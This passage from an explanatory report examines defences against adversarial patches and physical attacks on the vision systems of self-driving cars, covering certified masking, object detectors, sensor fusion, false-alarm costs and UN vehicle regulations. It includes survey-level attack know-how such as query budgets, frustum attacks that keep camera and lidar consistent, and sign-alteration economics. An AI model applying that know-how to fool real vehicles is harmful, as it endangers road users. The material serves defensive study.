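Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to protect any classifier by covering parts of the picture with blank squares called masks. Suppose the picture is 224 pixels wide and the patch is at most 32 pixels square, about 2% of the area. The defender wants six mask positions in each direction, 36 in all. The distance s between masks and the width m of each mask are then

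s = (224 − 32 + 1) / 6, rounded up = 33

m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64

The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction, with the last one moved in to fit within the image. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 31 pixels, so at least one of the 36 masks completely covers a 32-pixel patch wherever the attacker puts it.

To certify a clean photograph of a stop sign, the defender covers it with every possible pair of masks and runs the classifier each time. The 36 masks form 630 pairs, and each mask is also used alone, which makes 666 masked pictures. If the classifier labels all of them "stop", the photograph is certified.

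In use, the system doesn't know whether a picture contains a patch, so it follows these steps:

1. Put each of the 36 masks on the picture in turn. If all 36 answers agree, give that answer.
2. If they don't, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority's and add every second mask to it. If the answer stays the same throughout, give that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this check, give the majority answer.

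If an attacker adds a patch to the certified stop sign, the model might label 34 of the pictures with one mask "speed limit", one "yield" and one "stop". In the picture labelled "stop", the mask covers the patch.

The 36 answers can't all agree on a wrong label, because the mask over the patch leaves a picture identical to the clean photograph with that mask on it, and certification showed that the classifier labels this picture "stop". The "yield" answer fails the second step because one of the second masks covers the patch. This leaves the clean photograph with two masks on it, which the classifier also labels "stop". The minority answer "stop" passes because its first mask already covers the patch, so every second mask produces one of the 666 pictures from the certification. The system therefore answers "stop". This result doesn't depend on the pattern on the patch, so it holds for every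 pattern, including those computed with full knowledge of the defence.

### What the certificate costs and leaves out

PatchCleanser's best version, set to defend against patches covering up to 2% of the picture, labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. It certified 62.1% of the photographs, meaning it was guaranteed to label them correctly despite any such patch. The best earlier method certified 26.0% and labelled 54.6% of clean photographs correctly. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes certified accuracy as a lower bound. Real patches might also fail on many of the uncertified photographs, but the defence doesn't guarantee it.

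The certified share depends heavily on what the attacker may do:

| Images | Patch allowed | Correct, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | One square, 1% of the area | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | One square, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | One square, 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |

A road-sign classifier chooses among far fewer than 1,000 labels, so its certified share might be closer to the last row. But stickers on a sign usually cover more than 2% of a cropped picture. With a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture, the certified share of ImageNet photographs fell to 46.1%.

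Multiple patches are a bigger problem. On a sample of 500 photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. McAfee's first altered speed limit sign had four stickers. To defend against four patches, the system has to try sets of four masks, and 36 masks make 58,905 such sets before the second step begins. The defender also has to guess the largest patch size in advance, and the proof fails if the real patch is bigger.

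The version with 36 masks was also slow, taking about 0.67 seconds per picture, while a video camera records roughly 20 frames in that time. Using the fewest masks tested cut this to 0.08 seconds, but the masks had to be larger and the certified share dropped to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames or using several processors, and *PatchCURE* (2023) presents a way to trade some robustness for speed.

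Certifying an image also requires its true label. A manufacturer can report that 62% of its labelled test photographs are certified, but a car has no true label for the sign in front of it, so its software can't check whether that image is certified.

Certificates also exist for faint changes to every pixel, but they reduce accuracy on clean images much more. One network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven accuracy of 32.2% against changes of up to 8 levels, but it classifies only 44.7% of clean images correctly.

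### Weaker guarantees for object detectors

PatchCleanser compares single labels, but an object detector produces a list of boxes. Masks can shift a box, split it in two or cover a small object completely. A distant stop sign may be only 20 pixels wide, so a 64-pixel mask would cover the sign along with any sticker on it.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certificates to models that give one picture several labels, such as "car" and "person", but don't locate the objects. Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard (2021) covers models that draw boxes around objects. For certain objects, it guarantees that the system will either detect the object or raise an alert when an attacker tries to hide it with a patch. An attacker can still cause false alerts. That may be tolerable if a driver can take over, but a driverless car would need its own way of responding to an alert.

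ObjectSeeker, which the Princeton group published the following year, runs the detector on many masked copies of the picture and pools the boxes it finds. If a mask removes the patch and leaves enough of the object visible, the pool will include a box for the object. The guarantee requires only that at least one box overlaps the object enough, so the box may be badly placed.

Both systems guard against hiding attacks, but pooling boxes can't rule out an appearing attack, because the pool also includes any false sign that the detector finds in a masked copy. For cars that store a sign after a single detection, the appearing attack is the more practical of the two, and these defences offer no guarantee against it.

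### Do larger models resist better?

Larger models handle unusual pictures better. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They added random noise, geometric patterns and objects to pictures, and also used blurred photographs and drawings. On average, the share of correct answers lost was 13.4 percentage points lower for a model ten times as large, but only 3.2 points lower for one trained on ten times as much data. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to have more training data.

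The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than the quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on carefully selected, unlabelled pictures and lost 10.3% of its correct answers. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. Most versions of CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the web, did worse than expected for the size of their training sets.

None of these changes was computed to fool the models. The study measures how often a model fails on unusual images, and a model that does well on those can still fail on a perturbation computed from its gradient. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table is accurate on clean images but classifies no images correctly under attack.

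Size does help when combined with adversarial training. AdvXL has about a billion weights and was trained on attacked versions of about a billion web images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that it beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. Its accuracy on clean images, 83.9%, is slightly above the 82.6% median for the ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison, but well below the best, 91.0%. Training at a large enough scale can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost in making a model robust, but a model that large may be too slow for a small drone or a car's camera.

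*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training to vision-language models in two stages. The researchers train CLIP on attacked images, then do the same while teaching a larger model, LLaVA, to answer questions and follow instructions. They report that their models are more robust than earlier models of this kind and keep most of their usefulness.

This training addresses perturbations that prevent the model from recognising what is in the picture, but it doesn't teach the model to ignore a readable sign with an instruction to proceed. Better vision could make attacks with such signs easier, as GPT-4o's results with written signs suggested.

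### Defences tested on printed objects

Nearly all the defence scores above come from tests on image files. The leaderboard attacks change pixel values directly, and PatchCleanser's certified scores come from a proof rather than an attack.

The proof partly carries over to printed patches. It holds for any pixel values inside the patch, and a printed patch seen through a camera can produce only some of those. But it assumes that everything outside the patch stays the same. That assumption would fail if a glossy sticker threw glare across the rest of the sign, or if the camera was so close that the patch looked larger than the defender expected.

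In 2022, Jiang Liu and colleagues published Segment and Complete, a defence that removes patches from images. It uses a trained model to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, extends the marked area to a complete shape and blanks it before the object detector runs. The researchers tested it on APRICOT, a public collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in ordinary surroundings. With the defence, fewer of the patches made the detector report the attacker's chosen object.

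Those patches were made two years before the defence, so they were not designed to get past it. Liu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, but only on digital images. A stricter test would use printed patches designed to fool both the detector and the patch finder, photographed from the distances at which a car or drone has to react.

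## Why physical attacks are harder to defend against

A carmaker can encrypt the link between a camera and the car's computer, digitally sign every frame and check that nobody has changed the software. These measures can stop an attacker who alters image data, but they don't protect against stickers on a stop sign. The stickers change the scene before light reaches the lens, so the picture of the altered sign still has a valid signature.

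### What the attacker gains by altering the scene

The defender does not control what is in front of the camera. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide published by NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or pictures of other people. Such a service has more control than a car does, because it can reject a doubtful picture and ask for another. A car can't check who put up a sign, and it has to drive past whatever advertisements, T-shirts and lorries are in the street.

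A physical change can also be far larger than the changes that most guarantees cover. One of the few defences that Vassilev and colleagues consider resilient is randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and gives the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the same label, no perturbation with an L2 size below

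σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies, about 2.33 when p is 99%. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ at 0.5, the guarantee extends to perturbations of size 1.16. A sticker that covers a twentieth of the picture can have an L2 size of 69. Covering it at the same p would take noise about 30 times as large as the whole brightness range, and nothing in the picture would be recognisable. Certificates against patches avoid this problem, but they hold only up to a patch size that the defender chose in advance.

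An altered sign reaches every vehicle that passes it until someone takes it down. If 10,000 vehicles a day use a road and one in 50 runs the vulnerable model, the sign has 200 chances a day to mislead one of them, or 2,800 in two weeks. Someone who broke into a manufacturer's update server could reach even more cars, but the manufacturer can lock, monitor and restore its own server, which it cannot do with a road sign.

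The attacker can also buy or rent the car and study it for months. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. If it took two minutes to test a pattern on the car and record the response, 1,000 tries would take about 33 hours. The attack would probably take longer, because a dashboard gives less information than the models in those experiments, and a pattern that works in one position may fail in another.

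Extracting the model from the product would be more useful to an attacker. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cyber security, lists extracting proprietary software among the threats that manufacturers must consider. Tencent's researchers reached a Tesla's networks by breaking into its computer, and Swearingen reportedly extracted a detector from Flock's camera software. Neither case shows that the same is possible for every car, but a manufacturer that relies on secrecy has to protect every copy it sells.

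### The cost of false alarms

Instead of making the model resistant, a defender could add a detector that flags images that look tampered with. According to Vassilev and colleagues, research has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as defending against them. On the road, the detector also has to be right nearly all the time.

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a detector wrongly raises an alarm on only 0.1% of them, it produces 108 false alarms an hour.

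Requiring three alarms in a row may not remove many false alarms, because a shadow that resembles a patch in one frame will usually resemble one in the next. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would happen only about once in 9,300 hours. But if false alarms came in runs of 30 frames, there would still be 3.6 runs an hour, and the rule would remove hardly any of them. To give the driver only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the detector could then be wrong on no more than one frame in 3.6 million.

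Attacks are also very rare. If a car encountered an altered sign once in 10,000 hours of driving, 3.6 false alarms an hour would mean 36,000 false alarms for each real attack. A driver would stop paying attention to the alarm long before a real attack occurred. A driverless car would have to slow down, stop or rely less on its camera at every alarm. Anyone who learned what sets off the alarm could use it to stop traffic.

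### What the attacker has to overcome

The attacker has to finish the pattern before knowing the weather, the light, or the speed and lane of the cars that will pass. A car that stores the signs it has detected may need only one clear view of a sign to defeat an attack meant to hide it.

An attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign also learns very little from watching the traffic, because most drivers stop whether or not the dashboard shows the sign. Renting a car to test the pattern beforehand solves this for only one model. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried 30 combinations of attack and sign reader on commercial cars, and 28 failed, but an attacker at the roadside could not have told which ones.

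The object also remains as evidence. Investigators can photograph it, test it on the car's model and look for whoever made it. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to record data that helps to analyse attempted and successful cyber-attacks, and these records might show that several cars failed to detect the same sign at the same spot. A projector leaves much less evidence once someone switches it off and carries it away, but the attacker has to be nearby or leave equipment at the scene.

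Much of the research makes the attacker's job look easier than it is. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and perception software of self-driving cars. Most tested attacks on recorded data or in simulation. Black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar generally assumed full knowledge of the model. An attacker who must also fool those sensors therefore needs information that few attackers would have.

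### Maps, memory and inspection

A car that uses a stored map as a safeguard against hidden signs needs a rule for when the map and the camera conflict. The cautious rule is to follow the stricter source, so the car stops if either one shows a stop sign and uses the lower of two speed limits. A sign altered from 35 to 85 would then not make the car speed up, but a false stop sign or a poster misread as a 5 km/h limit could still slow it down. The rule trades more dangerous failures for unnecessary braking, which is usually safer but can cause a collision from behind.

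A car that checks the road signs it sees against a map needs an up-to-date map and its correct location. Khan and colleagues include false satellite-positioning signals among the attacks they review. If such signals made a car place itself on a parallel road, it would compare what its camera sees with the wrong signs on the map.

Spatial memorization helps against hiding attacks because the car remembers a sign it has already detected, but it makes appearing attacks worse because the car also remembers a false sign. A car could instead wait to accept a sign until it has been in view for, say, one second. This would block a stop sign that appears on an advertising screen for half a second, but at 50 km/h the car would travel 14 metres further before reacting to a real sign. It would not block a printed poster, which stays in view as long as a real sign.

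Removing the altered object protects every car at once, whatever vision model it runs, but someone has to find the object first. If a road crew inspects each sign every 30 days, an altered sign stays up for 15 days on average. At 200 cars a day, that is 3,000 passes. Crews would probably notice stickers on a sign, but they would have no reason to suspect a poster that looks like street art. Cars could help crews find altered signs sooner by reporting places where the camera and the map disagree. No published test appears to have measured how many altered signs such reports or inspections would catch.

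### Does a second sensor help?

A pattern printed to fool a camera has little effect on lidar or radar, so either could detect a pedestrian the camera misses. Lidar and radar are much less useful for checking the number on a speed limit sign, since 35 and 85 signs have the same shape.

Even for obstacles, the benefit depends on how the car combines its sensors. Suppose an attack on the camera works 90% of the time, whether it hides a real obstacle or creates a false one. Suppose also that the unattacked lidar misses 5% of real obstacles and confirms 1% of false ones, independently of the camera.

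| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle reported |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 90% |
| Either sensor is enough | 4.5% | 90.1% |
| Both sensors must agree | 90.5% | 0.9% |

Each rule for combining the sensors defeats one kind of attack but leaves the other about as effective as before. Real systems combine sensor data in more complex ways, but their designers still face the same choice about what the system should do when two sensors disagree. The Tesla that stopped for projected figures gave priority to its camera over its depth sensors.

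An attacker may also try to deceive a system while keeping its camera and lidar readings consistent. Khan and colleagues describe a common method of combining the two sensors, which projects the lidar's box around an object into the camera picture and accepts the match if it overlaps the camera's box enough. But a flat picture gives little information about distance. Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead and false lidar signals place it at 25 metres. The projected box is then 80% as wide and tall as the camera's box. If both boxes have the same centre, their overlap is 0.64, which passes a threshold of 0.5. Khan and colleagues cite work by Hallyburton and others on "frustum attacks", which keep camera and lidar consistent in this way and are named after the widening region of space behind a box in the picture.

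Other attacks use a physical object to fool the camera and the lidar directly. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes one that jointly adjusts a single object's shape, which affects the lidar's measurements, and its surface pattern, which affects the camera's picture. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) also studies physical attacks on combined sensors. Of the eight attacks on combined sensors that the survey lists, six are physical, and five of those required full knowledge of the model.

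Attacking one sensor may be enough if the model relies on it heavily. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) considers an attacker who targets only the lidar, using roadside lasers to add false points to its data. The attacker must also know the model's parameters and add more than 200 points consistently. The stripes that misled stereo cameras worked without access to the model's parameters, and they also misled a model that combined stereo with lidar.

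RAND's researchers recommended combining sensors too, and the case for doing so in a military search is fairly strong, since someone can send a camera to check a suspicious radar echo. For cars, the advice is common but the evidence for it is limited. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of their 48 studies proposed defences based on several sensors, but they say these proposals came without evidence that the combined system could handle the attack in question. They also simulated an attack that coordinated an infrared laser with false lidar signals to create a false obstacle that both sensors reported. The simulation shows that sensors can agree on an obstacle that does not exist, but not that anyone could aim both signals accurately at a moving car.

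### Second models, human review and retraining

Running several different models on the same data is cheaper than adding sensors. In *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, Rowe (2023), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that few altered inputs will fool more than one model, so disagreement between models can reveal tampering. He tested eight machine-learning methods that identified ship types from ten features of the ships' movements and dimensions. Altering the data made some methods perform much worse, including a simple neural network. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell only from 100% to 99.7%.

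The result is encouraging for ship-tracking data, but it is much weaker evidence about photographs, which contain thousands of values instead of ten. Researchers have computed perturbations against several image models at once, and Vassilev and colleagues note that some perturbations work on most pictures and across different network designs. A car that used two similar networks trained on similar photographs might well get the same wrong answer from both.

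A person would read most stop signs altered with stickers correctly, if the system showed them the picture in time. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passes doubtful cases to human analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples, or one for every 46 cases analysts had to review. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping and blurring. This kind of review also depends on the model being unsure, because an attack that makes it confidently wrong never reaches an analyst.

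Time also limits a person's ability to catch the vision system's mistakes. An analyst studying aerial pictures may have minutes, but a driver whose car has missed a stop sign has a few seconds and must already be watching the road.

Once someone has found an attack, retraining the network can make that pattern useless. Rowe notes that retraining important networks after every suspicious observation would take a lot of time, though Domino Data Lab says it has cut the process to days for the US Navy's mine detectors. A carmaker also has to check that the new model still reads ordinary signs correctly and then install it on every car. Meanwhile, the attacker can compute another pattern. Retraining works best against attacks that are easy to discover and expensive to replace, so it works better against a painted ship than against a sticker.

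### What current guidance and rules require

The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attacks, and it calls designing models that resist attack while staying accurate an open problem. It cites some studies in which models that combine several types of data were more resistant, and others in which attacks on all the types at once succeeded.

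UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the car-security company VicOne, it has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, test their protections, monitor vehicles in use and report to the authorities at least once a year.

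The regulation covers altered signs poorly. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but a sticker on a sign leaves every component untouched. The closest threat on its list is someone using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which makes sense for a gearbox but not for a sign on a public road. The regulation does suggest comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an approval authority could ask about altered signs, but the list does not require it to.

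Proposed changes do not appear to close this gap. In September 2026 the UN group responsible for the regulation was discussing vehicles built in several stages, arrangements between approval authorities, and separate approval of components, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules.

The main engineering standards have a similar gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a system's design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera that cannot cope with low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyber security, and VicOne says it is widely used to meet Regulation 155. When stickers fool a sign reader, nothing has broken and nobody has entered the car's electronics, so the problem could fall to a carmaker's safety team, its security team or neither. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, adds guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

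UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One version is a global technical regulation, which each country must write into its own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

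These rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, lists similar contents for the draft global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The approach suits adversarial examples in one respect, because a fixed set of altered signs would soon be out of date. But it leaves the manufacturer to decide which attacks to test, and the authority to judge whether that choice was reasonable.

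*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, another car-security company, says that a self-driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and prevent reasonably foreseeable harm. A competent driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it. Researchers have been publishing attacks of this kind since 2017, so a manufacturer would find it hard to call one unforeseeable. An authority could reasonably use that standard to ask for tests with altered signs, even if the rules do not list them.

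Rules for reporting physical attacks may be harder to settle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance that would have manufacturers report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run a car's functions. A sign that misleads a car without interfering with its electronics might not count as such a threat. If the sign caused a crash, the manufacturer would presumably have to report the crash, but not necessarily the sign.
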